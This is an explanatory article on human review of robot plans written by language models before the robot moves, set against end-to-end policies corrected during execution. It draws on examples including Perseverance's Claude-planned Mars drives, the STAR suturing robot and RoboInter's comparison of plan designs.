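# Human review of AI-generated robot plans before execution: what it catches and what it costs in autonomy

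## What a robot's plan is and when a person can check it

Plan review is a way of supervising robots in which a person inspects a robot's plan and approves, edits or rejects it before the robot moves. A plan here is any description of intended behaviour that exists before the movement and that a person can read or watch. It may be a list of steps, a program, a route or an animation. The planner is the software that writes the plan, and the executor is the software that turns it into motion.

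People were reviewing robot plans before language models could write them. *Semi-Autonomous Planning and Visualization in Virtual Reality* (LeMasurier, Allspaw and Yanco, 2021) describes the practice at the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals, where teams remotely operated humanoid robots over uneven terrain and had them use a hand drill. The robot made a plan from its sensor data and the operator's input, and the operator checked the plan, adjusted it if needed, and then let the robot carry it out. Language models now let people ask for a plan in ordinary sentences, which are often vague. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Move the object left", which doesn't specify which object, how far, or whose left.

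Other robots write no plan, because a learned model maps camera images and an instruction directly to motor commands. Engineers disagree about how much this matters. Some want a person to approve every plan, some prefer to correct the robot while it runs, and others let software check plans and call a person only in doubtful cases.

### A table to clear

Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot to clear a table on which stand a full cup, a bowl and a box. The cup and the bowl belong in the box. SHRIMP, the planning system that Schroder and colleagues built, handles almost exactly this job, with two cups instead of one. Its building blocks are primitives: ready-made actions such as grasp, release, or move to a position. A language model receives the robot's configuration, the list of primitives, the positions of the objects and the typed request, and returns a sequence. With the coordinates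 put into words, the plan for this table could read:

1. Home: both arms return to their starting position.
2. Pick and place: left arm, cup, to the left half of the box.
   - 2.1 Move the left gripper above the cup.
   - 2.2 Lower it to the cup.
   - 2.3 Close the gripper.
   - 2.4 Lift the cup.
   - 2.5 Move the right arm out of the way.
   - 2.6 Carry the cup to a point above the box.
   - 2.7 Lower the cup.
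   - 2.8 Open the gripper.
   - 2.9 Raise the gripper.
3. Pick and place: right arm, bowl, to the right half of the box, with the same nine movements and the arms swapped.
4. Home.

In the real system, each position is a row of seven numbers, three for the gripper's location and four for its orientation. The planner's inputs include the cup's location but not the fact that it contains tea. A careful person might want to empty the cup first, but this plan has no step for that.

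### Five designs, from nothing to read to a formal goal

An end-to-end policy, which has nothing readable between the instruction and the motor commands, would never produce that list. Most current end-to-end policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that build on a model pretrained on images and text and that output actions. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's latest VLA. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a VLA into three modules. The first encodes the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings, the second combines them and works out what to do, and the third issues motor commands, often in chunks of several future movements. Someone could print the numbers for the next chunk, but they would describe only part of one reach towards the cup.

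A reasoning VLA writes text before it outputs actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studies one called DeepThinkVLA. When the instruction is to turn on a stove, the model first writes a reasoning chain, a few sentences that locate the stove and its knob and name turning the knob as the goal. It then outputs ten small movements, which take ten simulation steps, and writes a new chain. A person can read each chain and could rewrite it, but reviewing every one would mean repeatedly stopping the arm mid-reach. Other models of this family reason in predicted images or in latent states, which are internal numbers without a fixed meaning for a reader. Trinh and colleagues count only text as something a person can read or rewrite. The degree to which a robot's actions depend on its stated plan and carry it out is called faithfulness.

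A hierarchical policy splits the work between two models. In the loop that *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes, a large vision-language model picks an instruction such as "pick up the cup", and a VLA turns it into movements. The large model takes a lot of compute, so it runs again only when some condition marks the subtask as over. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that people can interpret and correct such subtasks if the system reliably ties the words to things in the scene. However, they usually cannot read the whole plan. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), for example, the upper model generates the subtask afresh at every inference step from the current images and a memory of past events, so while the arm is reaching for the cup, the instructions for later subtasks do not exist yet.

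The message between the two levels can be a sentence, code, an image of the goal, or waypoints, which are positions for the gripper to pass through. According to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), sentences are flexible but can be ambiguous, code is precise but brittle, and images of the goal are rich but resource-intensive to generate. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a current Google model for the upper level, whose advertised strengths include tool orchestration and coordinating several robots.

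A language model can also write out the whole plan beforehand, as a list of primitives or as a program. *CaP-X* (2026) describes the programs as compositions of perception primitives (find the cup) and control primitives (close the gripper). Because a program can contain loops and conditions, a reader can see what the robot will do if the cup is missing, provided the program has a branch for that case. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) observes that once the program runs, the code rather than the model determines what comes next, and it handles only the cases it checks. A program can also describe only what its perception functions report and do only what its control primitives allow, a limit that *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) traces back to the first systems of this type. For example, a program can't check a cup for tea if no function detects liquid. Some newer agents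 get around this limit by writing their own code for measurement, image processing and motion control, which gives the reviewer much more to read.

Some planners of this sort do not set the whole plan in advance. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes planners that choose one operation, read the result and then choose the next. This suits jobs in which later steps depend on information the robot does not have at the start. It also means that a reviewer sees one step at a time.

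The most formal design uses a symbolic planner, a program that derives a sequence of actions by logic from a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted actions. In *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (Siburian, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model translates the camera image and the request into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for such problems. For the table, the goal would be two statements, "cup at box" and "bowl at box". A conventional planner finds the order of actions, and motion-planning software then looks for collision-free movements to match. The reviewer can inspect the objects, the assumed starting state and the goal as well as the steps, which is more than the other designs offer. But for jobs such as slicing food, the system uses learned skills, and the plan shows only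 the conditions before and after each skill and its start and end poses, not the path between them.

### How the plan reaches the person

The same plan can appear in several forms, and the choice affects what a reviewer has any chance of noticing.

| Form | What it shows of the table job | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Step list | Which objects, in which order, with which arm | The paths, and what happens if a step fails |
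| Code | The steps plus loops, conditions and retries | Whether the perception results it relies on are right |
| Behaviour tree (a branching diagram of actions, conditions and fallbacks) | What the robot tries next if a grasp fails | Which branch will run, and the movements inside each action |
| Route on a map | How a mobile robot gets to the table | Everything the arms do once it is there |
| Simulated playback | Arms and objects in motion | Differences between the simulated table and the real one |
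| Predicted images | How the table should look after a step | The movement that leads there |

Code deserves some suspicion because it looks exact even when its inputs are wrong. Those inputs are boxes, outlines and poses from perception software. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that nothing in the program checks them, so errors compound as it runs. If the detector has labelled the bowl as the cup, a reviewer can't tell from the code.

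Playback can show only how the robot will move, or it can also simulate what happens to the objects it handles. In the virtual-reality interface of LeMasurier and colleagues, the operator places waypoints around a three-dimensional scan of the scene, and a virtual copy of the robot then performs the planned motion. Schroder and colleagues use a digital twin, a simulation of the particular robot and its surroundings that includes physics. The user can run the plan one primitive at a time and see whether a bowl released at the edge of the box falls in or off the side.

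Predicted images come from a learned model instead of a physics engine. *APIVOT* (2026) calls them "visual thoughts" and adds them to the model's written reasoning when a picture of the future scene would help verify a subgoal. They are mainly for the model, which uses them to write the rest of the plan. For a person looking at them, a convincing image of a cleared table is not evidence that the arm can clear it.

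### Three kinds of error

It helps to sort the mistakes in the table plan by the earliest point at which a person could see them.

Some errors are visible in the plan's text. Step 3 might name the box instead of the bowl, or send the cup to the wrong place. A reader can catch these errors with only the plan and a glance at the table. The same is true of the missing step for emptying the cup, although it is harder to catch because every step listed is correct.

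Other errors are visible only in simulation. For example, the right arm's path in step 3 might take the bowl through the cup already in the box. The coordinates imply the collision, but few people would find it in rows of seven numbers. In a cooking example from Siburian and colleagues, one arm picks up a cucumber, lays it on the cutting board and holds it there while the other takes the knife and slices. The steps and their order are sensible, but the motion planner rejected the plan because the arms would collide when the second one reached for the knife. Software can remove some of these errors before anyone reviews the plan. SHRIMP, for instance, raises the arm's path or pulls one arm back when it detects a likely collision.

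The last kind appears only during execution, for example when the grip slips because the cup is wet. A simulation has to assume values for friction and weight, and it may also control the hand differently. In SHRIMP, the simulated gripper accepts direct torque commands but the physical one does not, so the software approximates torque through the duty cycle, roughly the share of time the motor receives power. Grip strength can therefore differ between the simulation and the robot. This kind also includes anything that happens after the review, such as a guest moving the bowl.

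Which group an error falls into depends on the equipment. A spill would move into the second group if the simulator modelled liquid and had the information that the cup was full. With an end-to-end policy, all three kinds of error appear only once the arm is moving, unless somebody runs the policy in simulation first.

### Approving, editing, vetoing, interrupting

Approval is the simplest form of review. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) describes a system for dismantling electric-vehicle batteries in which the operator states an intent, reads an ordered list of actions and approves it with a single "Go". The operator sets no grasp or motion parameters.

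Editing a plan gives the person more control but takes more work. SHRIMP's users can reword the request, add or reorder primitives, or change a number such as the bowl's final position, while a red arrow in the simulation marks the new pose. Rewording the request may change steps the person has already checked as well as the faulty one, because language models can return different plans for similar requests.

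A time-limited veto makes execution the default. The robot displays its plan, waits for perhaps ten seconds, and moves unless somebody objects. It therefore also moves when the person who might have objected has left the room.

Interruption happens after the robot has started moving. The person sees the cup tilt and stops the arm or gives a new instruction. Hi Robot, one of the hierarchical policies that Qin and colleagues cover, updates its subtask when a user intervenes. Only interruption can deal with a slipping grip, and it works only if the person reacts before the cup falls.

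*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and manipulators, set out ten levels of automation that are still commonly used to describe how people and computers share decisions. At level 1, the human makes all the decisions. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6, the computer informs the human in time to veto the action. At level 10, the computer does the whole job if it decides to, and tells the human only if it decides to.

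Editing a plan has no level of its own. It starts at levels 3 and 4, where the computer suggests and the human is free to do something else, and ends at level 5, when the human approves the altered plan. Interruption fits the scale less well. From level 7 upwards the computer acts, and the levels differ mainly in what it reports, but a person who can stop the robot does more than receive reports. Part of the difficulty is that one scale has to cover every kind of automation. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and executing), so that a robot can be described as needing permission for its decisions but not for its movements.

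A newer scheme, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), uses some of the same words differently. It names its five levels after the user's role. The level 4 user, an "approver", hears from the agent only when the agent fails, reaches a risky state or needs a permission, which is close to what the third camp wants for robots. Someone who reads and rewrites every table plan is nearer to the level 2 "collaborator", who can modify the agent's work freely and take over at any point.

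*How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) treats autonomy as the extent to which a robot acts on its own accord, from teleoperation through semi-autonomous control to full autonomy. To measure how much autonomy review takes away, it is more useful to count the share of its tasks and the share of its working time that a robot completes without waiting for or needing a person. The two shares can differ. Suppose a robot clears ten tables, each table takes four minutes of movement, and a person spends one minute approving each plan. The robot works unaided for four-fifths of the time but finishes no table without a person. Questionnaires on "perceived autonomy" measure neither share. Schroder and colleagues use one to ask whether the system let the user do things their own way, which is the person's autonomy and can rise while the robot's falls.

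## The case for approving the plan before the robot moves

People who want a person to approve every plan accept that the robot will finish no job without one, because errors are easiest to fix before the robot moves. If step 3 of the table plan sends the bowl to the floor instead of the box, the reviewer can correct it by changing one word, before the robot drops the bowl and someone has to sweep up the pieces.

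The value of review depends on the job. Suppose a share *p* of plans contain a serious fault, a reviewer finds a share *d* of those faults, and each fault that gets through causes a loss *L*, measured here in time. Review then saves an average of *p* × *d* × *L* per plan, and is worthwhile when that exceeds the time spent reviewing. If one in fifty table plans would spill the tea, the reviewer notices half of those, and a spill takes ten minutes to clean up, review saves six seconds per table. A one-minute review would therefore take more time than it saves. For a planetary rover with two years of work ahead of it and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of getting permanently stuck on each drive, the same reviewer would save about 53 minutes of rover time per drive. The case for approval is strongest where *L* is very large because nobody can undo the damage, but it would fail for any job if *d*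 were close to zero.

Rovers can get stuck permanently. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of NASA's Spirit in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again. A surgical robot that cuts the wrong tissue also does permanent damage. Spirit complicates the case for human approval, though, because people had planned its routes, which shows that expert planning doesn't always prevent such a loss.

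### The Mars drives of December 2025

Mars rover drivers have little choice but to work from plans, because a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars and nobody can steer a rover live. *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs Perseverance for NASA, describes the routine of the past 28 years. Human drivers study the terrain, sketch a route as a chain of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send it to the rover, which carries it out. For the drives of 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL kept this routine but had Claude write the first draft of the plan.

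The engineers worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having the model write and run code. They supplied images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera orbiting Mars, along with ground-slope data and material from their years of driving the rover. Claude identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples. It built a path out of ten-metre segments, criticised its draft and revised the waypoints. It then wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a special-purpose language that dates from an earlier Mars mission.

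Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a digital twin of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings a rover transmits about its own state. JPL says the purpose was to ensure that the commands were compatible with the flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route. No person can read half a million values, so even this careful approval relied heavily on software.

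The engineers also reviewed the route themselves and, by Anthropic's account, needed to make only minor changes. The one change it describes was in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level camera images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, and the drivers split the route there more precisely than Claude had. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, an annotated image of the 10 December drive, shows that the rover drivers also set the first stretch of that route themselves, using pictures the rover had taken of the ground ahead. JPL's release therefore overstates the AI's role when it describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners".

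In both places the drivers had better information than the planner. That is a good argument for review, but giving the planner the ground images would be a simpler remedy. Nobody has reported whether the drivers would still have found something to change if the planner had had those images.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later, the second time in two and a half hours. The approved plan consisted of waypoints and a boundary, and the rover worked out the rest. Between waypoints it steers with AutoNav, its self-driving software, which could choose only paths inside marked "keep-in zones". JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the alternative paths it evaluated from moment to moment on 10 December. Such a plan seems much more workable to approve than a list of every movement. It also leaves the rover a lot to do. JPL's *NASA’s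 Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that Perseverance has driven more than 90% of its total distance with AutoNav assessing the terrain, against about 5% for Spirit and its twin Opportunity.

JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude in this way will cut route-planning time in half, according to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the figure. JPL's own release does not include the estimate, and neither organisation breaks it down. It is unclear, for example, whether the halved time includes checking Claude's route.

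The two drives show that a language model can draft a route that experts accept after small edits and a rover then completes. They are too few to show how reliably it can do this, since a planner whose routes failed three times out of four would still produce two good drives in a row about one time in sixteen. They also don't show that the review prevented anything, because nobody drove the unedited route, and AutoNav might have kept clear of the ripples anyway. Together the drives cover 456 metres, about 1% of the distance the rover had driven by October 2026.

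Mars is also a favorable case for plan review. The rover has to wait for its instructions anyway, so a review on Earth adds little delay, and the reviewers have years of practice with this one robot. A household with a two-armed robot that clears the table has neither advantage.

### Rewriting a reasoning chain

Supporters of plan approval also argue that a person can change a written plan by editing its text, without retraining the model. To change what an end-to-end policy does, engineers usually have to collect new examples and train the model again.

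*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that a robot's intentions can be made readable without reducing its performance. The study trained OpenVLA, then the strongest open vision-language-action model, to write a reasoning chain before it acted. The chain restates the task, lists the steps, names the current one, gives a direction such as "move left", and locates the gripper and the objects in the camera image. On a real robot arm, the model succeeded in 66% of trials with the chain and 44% without it. From an unfamiliar camera angle, the figures were 64% and 30%.

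The correction experiment used the tasks on which the robot had done worst: putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up an unfamiliar object, and picking up any object that was not yellow. Without help, the robot succeeded 32% of the time. An operator could then interrupt once per attempt to say what was wrong, for example that the cup was tall or that the screwdriver was in the back right corner. ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning chain to match, and the robot continued from the corrected chain, which stayed fixed for five steps. With these corrections, the success rate rose to 80%.

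A person's help might improve any robot's results, so the comparison with other models matters more than the headline figure. Zawalski and colleagues gave the same single correction to OpenVLA without a reasoning chain and to RT-2-X, a much larger model from Google. Because neither had a chain to edit, ChatGPT rewrote the task instruction to include the correction. Neither improved as much as the model with a chain, which suggests that the editable text accounted for part of that model's gain.

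But the operator spoke up after the arm had started moving, having watched it go wrong. The experiment is evidence that people can correct a robot through its text, and only indirect evidence for reading the text beforehand. One failure does suggest that reading beforehand could have helped. The robot had to pick up a screwdriver and reached for a hammer, and its chain had already labelled the hammer as the screwdriver. Anyone who compared the text with the table could have caught this before the arm moved. (The method also assumes that the actions follow the text, and Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that the model could write one plan and do something else.)

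Another version predicts the gripper's next four positions, which gives an operator a rough preview of the motion. It succeeded 60% of the time on a shared set of tasks, compared with 69% for the original. The preview may not have caused the drop, because this version also updated object locations less often.

Editing a chain requires no retraining, but someone first had to teach the model to write chains, and generating the training text for 2.5 million recorded robot steps took seven days. More importantly, the model learns nothing from a correction, so if it keeps mistaking the same hammer for a screwdriver, someone has to correct it each time. In the older alternative, a person demonstrates the right movements by remote control and engineers retrain the model on them. This takes more work each time but can fix the fault permanently. Editing therefore suits one-off errors better than recurring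 ones. The percentages come from a 2024 model on tasks chosen because it was bad at them, so they don't show how often current robots need help.

### Spoken changes before the first movement

Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani (2025), in *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning*, tested a system closer to what supporters of plan approval have in mind, in which the robot stays still until the user sends the final plan. The system turns a single video of a person doing a job into a behaviour tree, and software replaces the numerical positions with phrases such as "plate center, touching, turning 90°". The user reads the tree on a screen and asks aloud for changes, and the language model GPT-4o makes them. If the result is bad, the user can restore the previous version.

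One of their examples would help with the full cup on the table. If a person tells the language model that "the cup is full", the model may allow more time for carrying it, which makes a spill less likely. Here too, the person supplies a fact the planner did not have.

In a pilot test, a researcher repaired two failed plans. In the first, the vision system had placed the spout of a jug below the rim of a glass, and the jug hit the glass. The researcher asked the robot to pour without touching the glass and then tilt the jug back. The model changed "below" to "above" and added the tilt, and the robot poured the water. In the second, similar height errors made the robot lift a sponge off the tray it was meant to clean and then press down with more than 60 newtons, about the weight of a six-kilogram object. After the researcher explained that the task was to clean a tray with a sponge, the model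 corrected the heights and also made the arm less stiff, a sensible change nobody had asked for.

Both faults were readable on the screen, in ordinary words, before the robot moved. That is encouraging, but the researcher was working on plans that had already failed, and it is much harder to notice the word "below" in a plan that looks fine than to fix it after a failure.

Ten people, four of whom had never programmed a robot, then tried the system. They started from a plan that cleaned only the top part of the tray and had to extend it to the whole surface. All ten ended up with a working plan, after an average of 2.4 requests. Users rated the results of 4 of the 24 requests as only partly satisfying and 3 as unsatisfactory.

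In the partly satisfying cases, the model either left out some of what the user wanted or added changes the user had not requested. A user who checks only the requested correction could approve those additions without reading them. In the unsatisfactory cases, the model's changes were illogical or incoherent. The users noticed, went back to the earlier version and got what they wanted in later attempts.

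Merlo and colleagues also gave the model 20 machine-written requests to pour more or less water. It failed on 3, all among the 10 that expressed the wish indirectly. When asked to "leave a little less space in the glass", it reduced the pouring angles, which would have left more space. When asked to stop before the glass got too full, it only slowed down the movement that tilts the jug back. A person who reread the plan could have caught both mistakes, so a sensible approval procedure would include another review after every edit, though this means more work for the reviewer. These plans were simple, without conditions or parallel actions, and Merlo and colleagues expect more complex trees to be harder for non-experts to understand and control.

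### Choosing between suture plans

One would expect people to insist on approval most in surgery, where the harm can be permanent. Surgery is also hard to plan in advance, because the patient's breathing moves the tissue. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which sews two ends of bowel together through small incisions.

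When the operator starts a planning round, the software waits for the pause in the breathing cycle, when the tissue is still, and generates two suture plans. It filters out noise, predicts whether the tool would collide with the tissue, and replaces unusable plans. The operator then chooses evenly spaced stitches, with or without extra ones in the corners, and approves the choice. The robot places a stitch, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, pulls the stitch tight, and images the tissue again. If the tissue has moved by more than 3 millimetres, the software prompts the operator to start a new round of planning and approval. Otherwise it suggests keeping the old plan.

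The 3-millimetre rule sets a condition under which the approval expires. This is a good answer to one of the standard objections to approval, that the world can change after the person has said yes. The table robot could use a similar rule and ask again if a guest moves the bowl.

Saeidi and colleagues report that STAR completed more than 83% of the suturing autonomously, against 57.8% for their previous system, whose operator had to monitor every sub-step. Approving whole plans may give a robot more autonomy than supervising each step, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of approval. The new system also tracked breathing, filtered its plans and predicted collisions, and the old one worked on tissue that the surgeons had fixed in place outside the body.

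The 83% is the share of stitches that succeeded at the first attempt in synthetic tissue, according to two of the researchers in Robohub's *Interview with Axel Krieger and Justin Opfermann* (2022). Surgeons did worse, both by hand and with a remotely operated robot. A review article, *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, gives 66.28% for live animals. So roughly one stitch in three needed another try in a living animal, compared with one in six in the synthetic bowel. The share of the work that STAR did unaided is lower still if one also counts the time spent waiting for approvals and for the assistant with the thread.

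Missed stitches appear only during execution, so STAR's operator corrected them as they happened by adjusting the robot's position slightly and repeating the stitch. All four pigs survived the week of observation, and the joins were similar to hand-sewn ones in strength and healing. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, another review, calls STAR the most advanced preclinical example of autonomous surgical assistance, which shows how small the evidence base is.

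### Who decided what

An approved plan leaves a record. NASA's image of the 10 December drive uses different colours for the AI-planned route, the stretch the drivers set, the zones open to AutoNav and the path the rover took. If Perseverance had got stuck, investigators could have started by looking up who or what chose that ground. After an accident with an end-to-end policy, they would have to infer what the robot was trying to do from the camera images and motor commands.

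The record's usefulness depends on what it includes. NASA's caption, for instance, does not mention the change near the sand ripples, so the public can't tell which waypoints are Claude's and which are corrections. A bare log of approvals can also be unfair, because it records that somebody pressed "Go" but not whether that person had any real chance of spotting the fault in rows of coordinates. To assign responsibility sensibly, an organisation would have to keep what the reviewer saw, including the simulation and the versions before and after each edit. Merlo and colleagues' system produces some of this as a by-product, since every spoken request creates a new version of the tree.

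European law requires that people be able to oversee and stop a robot, but not that anyone approve its plans. Article 14 of the EU AI Act obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, override or disregard their output, and halt them with a stop button or something similar. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act requires human confirmation before anyone acts on an output, and two people must normally verify a match. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone these rules to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Machinery Regulation, which matters more for most robots, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires emergency stops on most machines, and a supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery must be able to receive information from it and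 stop it remotely. If a machine's behaviour evolves by itself, people must be able to correct it at all times, and the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year.

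## The case for end-to-end policies corrected while they run

European law requires that people be able to stop and correct a robot, and some developers think this is all the supervision most robots need. They would let the table robot start at once, watch it, and tell it what to change, mainly because the details that decide whether a job succeeds are hard to write down beforehand.

### What a list of steps leaves out

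Step 2.3 of the table plan, "Close the gripper", doesn't specify how hard to grip. The right force depends on whether the cup is wet, which the robot may only find out by touching it. *Introducing Helix 02*, an account by the humanoid-robot company Figure of its control system, describes many such tasks. In one, the robot pushes exactly 5 ml out of a syringe while the plunger's resistance varies, so no reviewer could have specified the forces in advance. Sensors in the robot's fingertips register forces as small as three grams, one network sets targets for the joints 200 times a second, and another adjusts balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

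Figure criticises humanoids that replay motions planned offline: "If an object shifts or a contact unfolds differently, behavior collapses." That is a fair objection to replaying a fixed motion, but a plan can be approved without fixing the motion. Perseverance's drivers approved waypoints and left the steering to AutoNav. Similarly, a person could approve "put the cup in the box" and leave the grip to a fast controller. Contact and timing are good reasons to keep people out of the details of a movement, but they have little bearing on whether a person should approve the steps.

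Another argument is that a written plan is a bottleneck. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a general-purpose robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, points out that "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle. The look of a neatly folded T-shirt is also hard to put into words. *RoboInter1.5* (2026) argues more generally that language "struggles to convey dense, high-frequency physical cues". If the planner passes on only a sentence, anything else it inferred from the camera images is lost.

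Figure's *Helix*, the predecessor of Helix 02, passes numbers between its models instead of sentences. A vision-language model condenses the scene and the instruction into "a single continuous latent vector", and a smaller, faster model turns this into movement. Because Figure trains the two models together, they learn a shared code that can carry more detail than a sentence, but nobody can read it. Using sentences may lose less than the word "bottleneck" suggests, though, because the model that produces the movement usually has the camera images as well, and these can show the handle even if the sentence doesn't describe it.

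*RoboInter* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much different kinds of correct annotation help a motion model, scoring from 0 to 1 how closely its predicted movements matched recorded ones. The model scored 0.309 with no annotations, and naming the current subtask raised this only to 0.315. Adding the type of skill and boxes around the object, the gripper and the place to grasp raised the score to 0.344, and adding the gripper's path across the image raised it to 0.386.

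Words alone helped very little, which supports the bottleneck argument. Some of the gain from the path was to be expected, because the path came from the same recordings as the movements the model had to predict. But a person can review boxes and a path drawn on a photograph about as easily as a sentence, so the result counts against plans that consist only of words, not against plans that include pictures.

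The last argument is that a policy that keeps receiving camera images doesn't need to predict the whole job in advance. If a guest moves the bowl, the next images show its new place and the arm can go there, whereas an approved plan would need revising. As evidence that this works on long tasks, Figure shows a video of a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a four-minute run of 61 actions, without human help. Figure gives no success rate, so the video shows that such a run is possible but not how often one fails.

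### How a policy produces its movements

Like other VLAs, π0.7 turns camera images, joint positions and a prompt into a chunk of future movements. The robot often carries out only the first part of the chunk before the model takes in new images and predicts the next chunk. Engineers train the model on many recorded episodes, adjusting it to make the recorded movements more probable given the accompanying images and prompt.

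A component called the action expert writes the chunk, usually by a method called flow matching. It starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a plausible movement. The randomness is useful because there is often more than one good way to do a task. If half the people in the training data reached around the left side of the cup and half around the right, a model that averaged their movements would drive the gripper into the cup. Starting from random numbers lets the model produce a movement around one side instead. As a result, the same policy may move differently the next time, even given the same view of the table.

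Suppose the table robot predicts one second of movement at a time and carries out half of it before using new camera images to predict again. Clearing the table takes four minutes, so the job consists of 480 chunks. Only the first can exist when the person gives the instruction, because the second depends on images the cameras will take half a second later. There is therefore no plan for the whole job that a person could approve beforehand. A person could run the policy in simulation and watch one way the job might go, but the real run would start to differ as soon as the real images differed from the simulated ones.

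The prompt is the part a person can settle beforehand. For π0.7 this can include the next subtask, pictures of how the scene should look shortly, and labels for speed, quality and mistakes. Ai and colleagues added the labels so that they could train on clumsy and failed attempts without teaching the robot to imitate them. Each recorded episode has a quality score from 1 to 5, and at run time the prompt can specify a 5, high speed and no mistakes, though the robot will still make some. This gives the user some say over how the robot works, which a step list rarely does.

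### Which of these systems still write text

Few current systems go straight from instruction to movement. In π0.7, a second model, which Ai and colleagues call the high-level policy, normally writes the next subtask. A person can write the subtask instead, taking over the planning one step at a time, or leave the subtask out.

Ai and colleagues use this for what they call verbal coaching. A person talks the robot through an unfamiliar job, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one instruction at a time. Engineers can then train the high-level policy on the recorded instructions, after which the robot does the job by itself. The effect lasts, unlike that of an edit to a reasoning chain, but it requires a round of training, which a household is unlikely to do itself.

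Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a VLA that can write out its thinking before it acts. When sorting clothes, for example, it may write that the gripper should move left to get closer to the clothes. The developers can display these thoughts and use them to predict the robot's next steps. This helps someone watching the robot, but each thought describes the next movement, not the outcome of the job, and the model acts on it without waiting for approval.

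With thinking turned on, the robot also got further in jobs with several steps. The developers say that translating an instruction into short written steps, and then the steps into movements, is more robust than going directly from instruction to movement. This comes from a leading developer of VLAs, and it counts against the view that text only gets in the way.

Figure's robots take instructions in ordinary language, such as "Pick up the ketchup". The upper model then passes a list of numbers to the lower one, so the user can change the instruction but can't read or edit the robot's interpretation of it.

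### Three designs built on one planner

It is hard to compare these designs across companies, because the robots, the training data and the tests all differ. Li and colleagues removed some of these differences by building three versions from one planner. They first trained a vision-language model on questions about robot videos, such as where the object is, where to grasp it and what comes next. The material came from 230,000 recorded episodes in 571 scenes. They then attached it to a motion model in different ways:

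- The implicit version uses the trained planner to interpret images and writes no plan. Its knowledge of planning affects the movements only through its internal numbers.
- The explicit version is a single model that writes a short plan and produces the movements. On the real robot, the plan contained the current subtask, a box for where to grasp and a box for the gripper.
- The modular version keeps planner and executor apart. The planner writes the same kind of plan, and the executor receives it as an input.

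A baseline had the same general design but no trained planner. All four controlled a real robot arm in four jobs: putting pens in a cup, stacking cups, folding towels and brushing clutter off a board. Each had 15 attempts per job under familiar conditions, and 15 more with changes such as new objects, positions or backgrounds. Added up over the four jobs, the successes were:

| Version | Readable plan | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
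|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | 39 of 60 (65%) | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Implicit | No | 46 of 60 (77%) | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Explicit | Yes | 41 of 60 (68%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Modular | Yes | 43 of 60 (72%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |

Li and colleagues conclude that the implicit version is better under familiar conditions and that the explicit version is more robust to change. The evidence for the second claim is very weak, because the two versions differ by only one attempt in sixty under unfamiliar conditions. The five-attempt gap under familiar conditions could also easily be chance. The clearest result is that the trained planner helped a lot under unfamiliar conditions, whether or not the robot wrote anything down.

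The versions also differed in their training data, not only in their use of text. The last stage of training used a mixture of new demonstrations and the large annotated collection for the explicit and modular versions, but only the new demonstrations for the implicit version. The extra variety may explain why the explicit version's performance fell less when conditions changed, and Li and colleagues credit it for that version's robustness.

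Results on two other tasks are consistent with the arguments on both sides. The implicit version was better at pulling a metal tool out of a slot 1.5 centimetres wide and inserting it into another, which depends mostly on precise contact. The explicit version was better at sorting unfamiliar objects into the containers named in the instruction. If this pattern holds, writing a plan helps a robot choose what to do but slightly hinders its fine movements.

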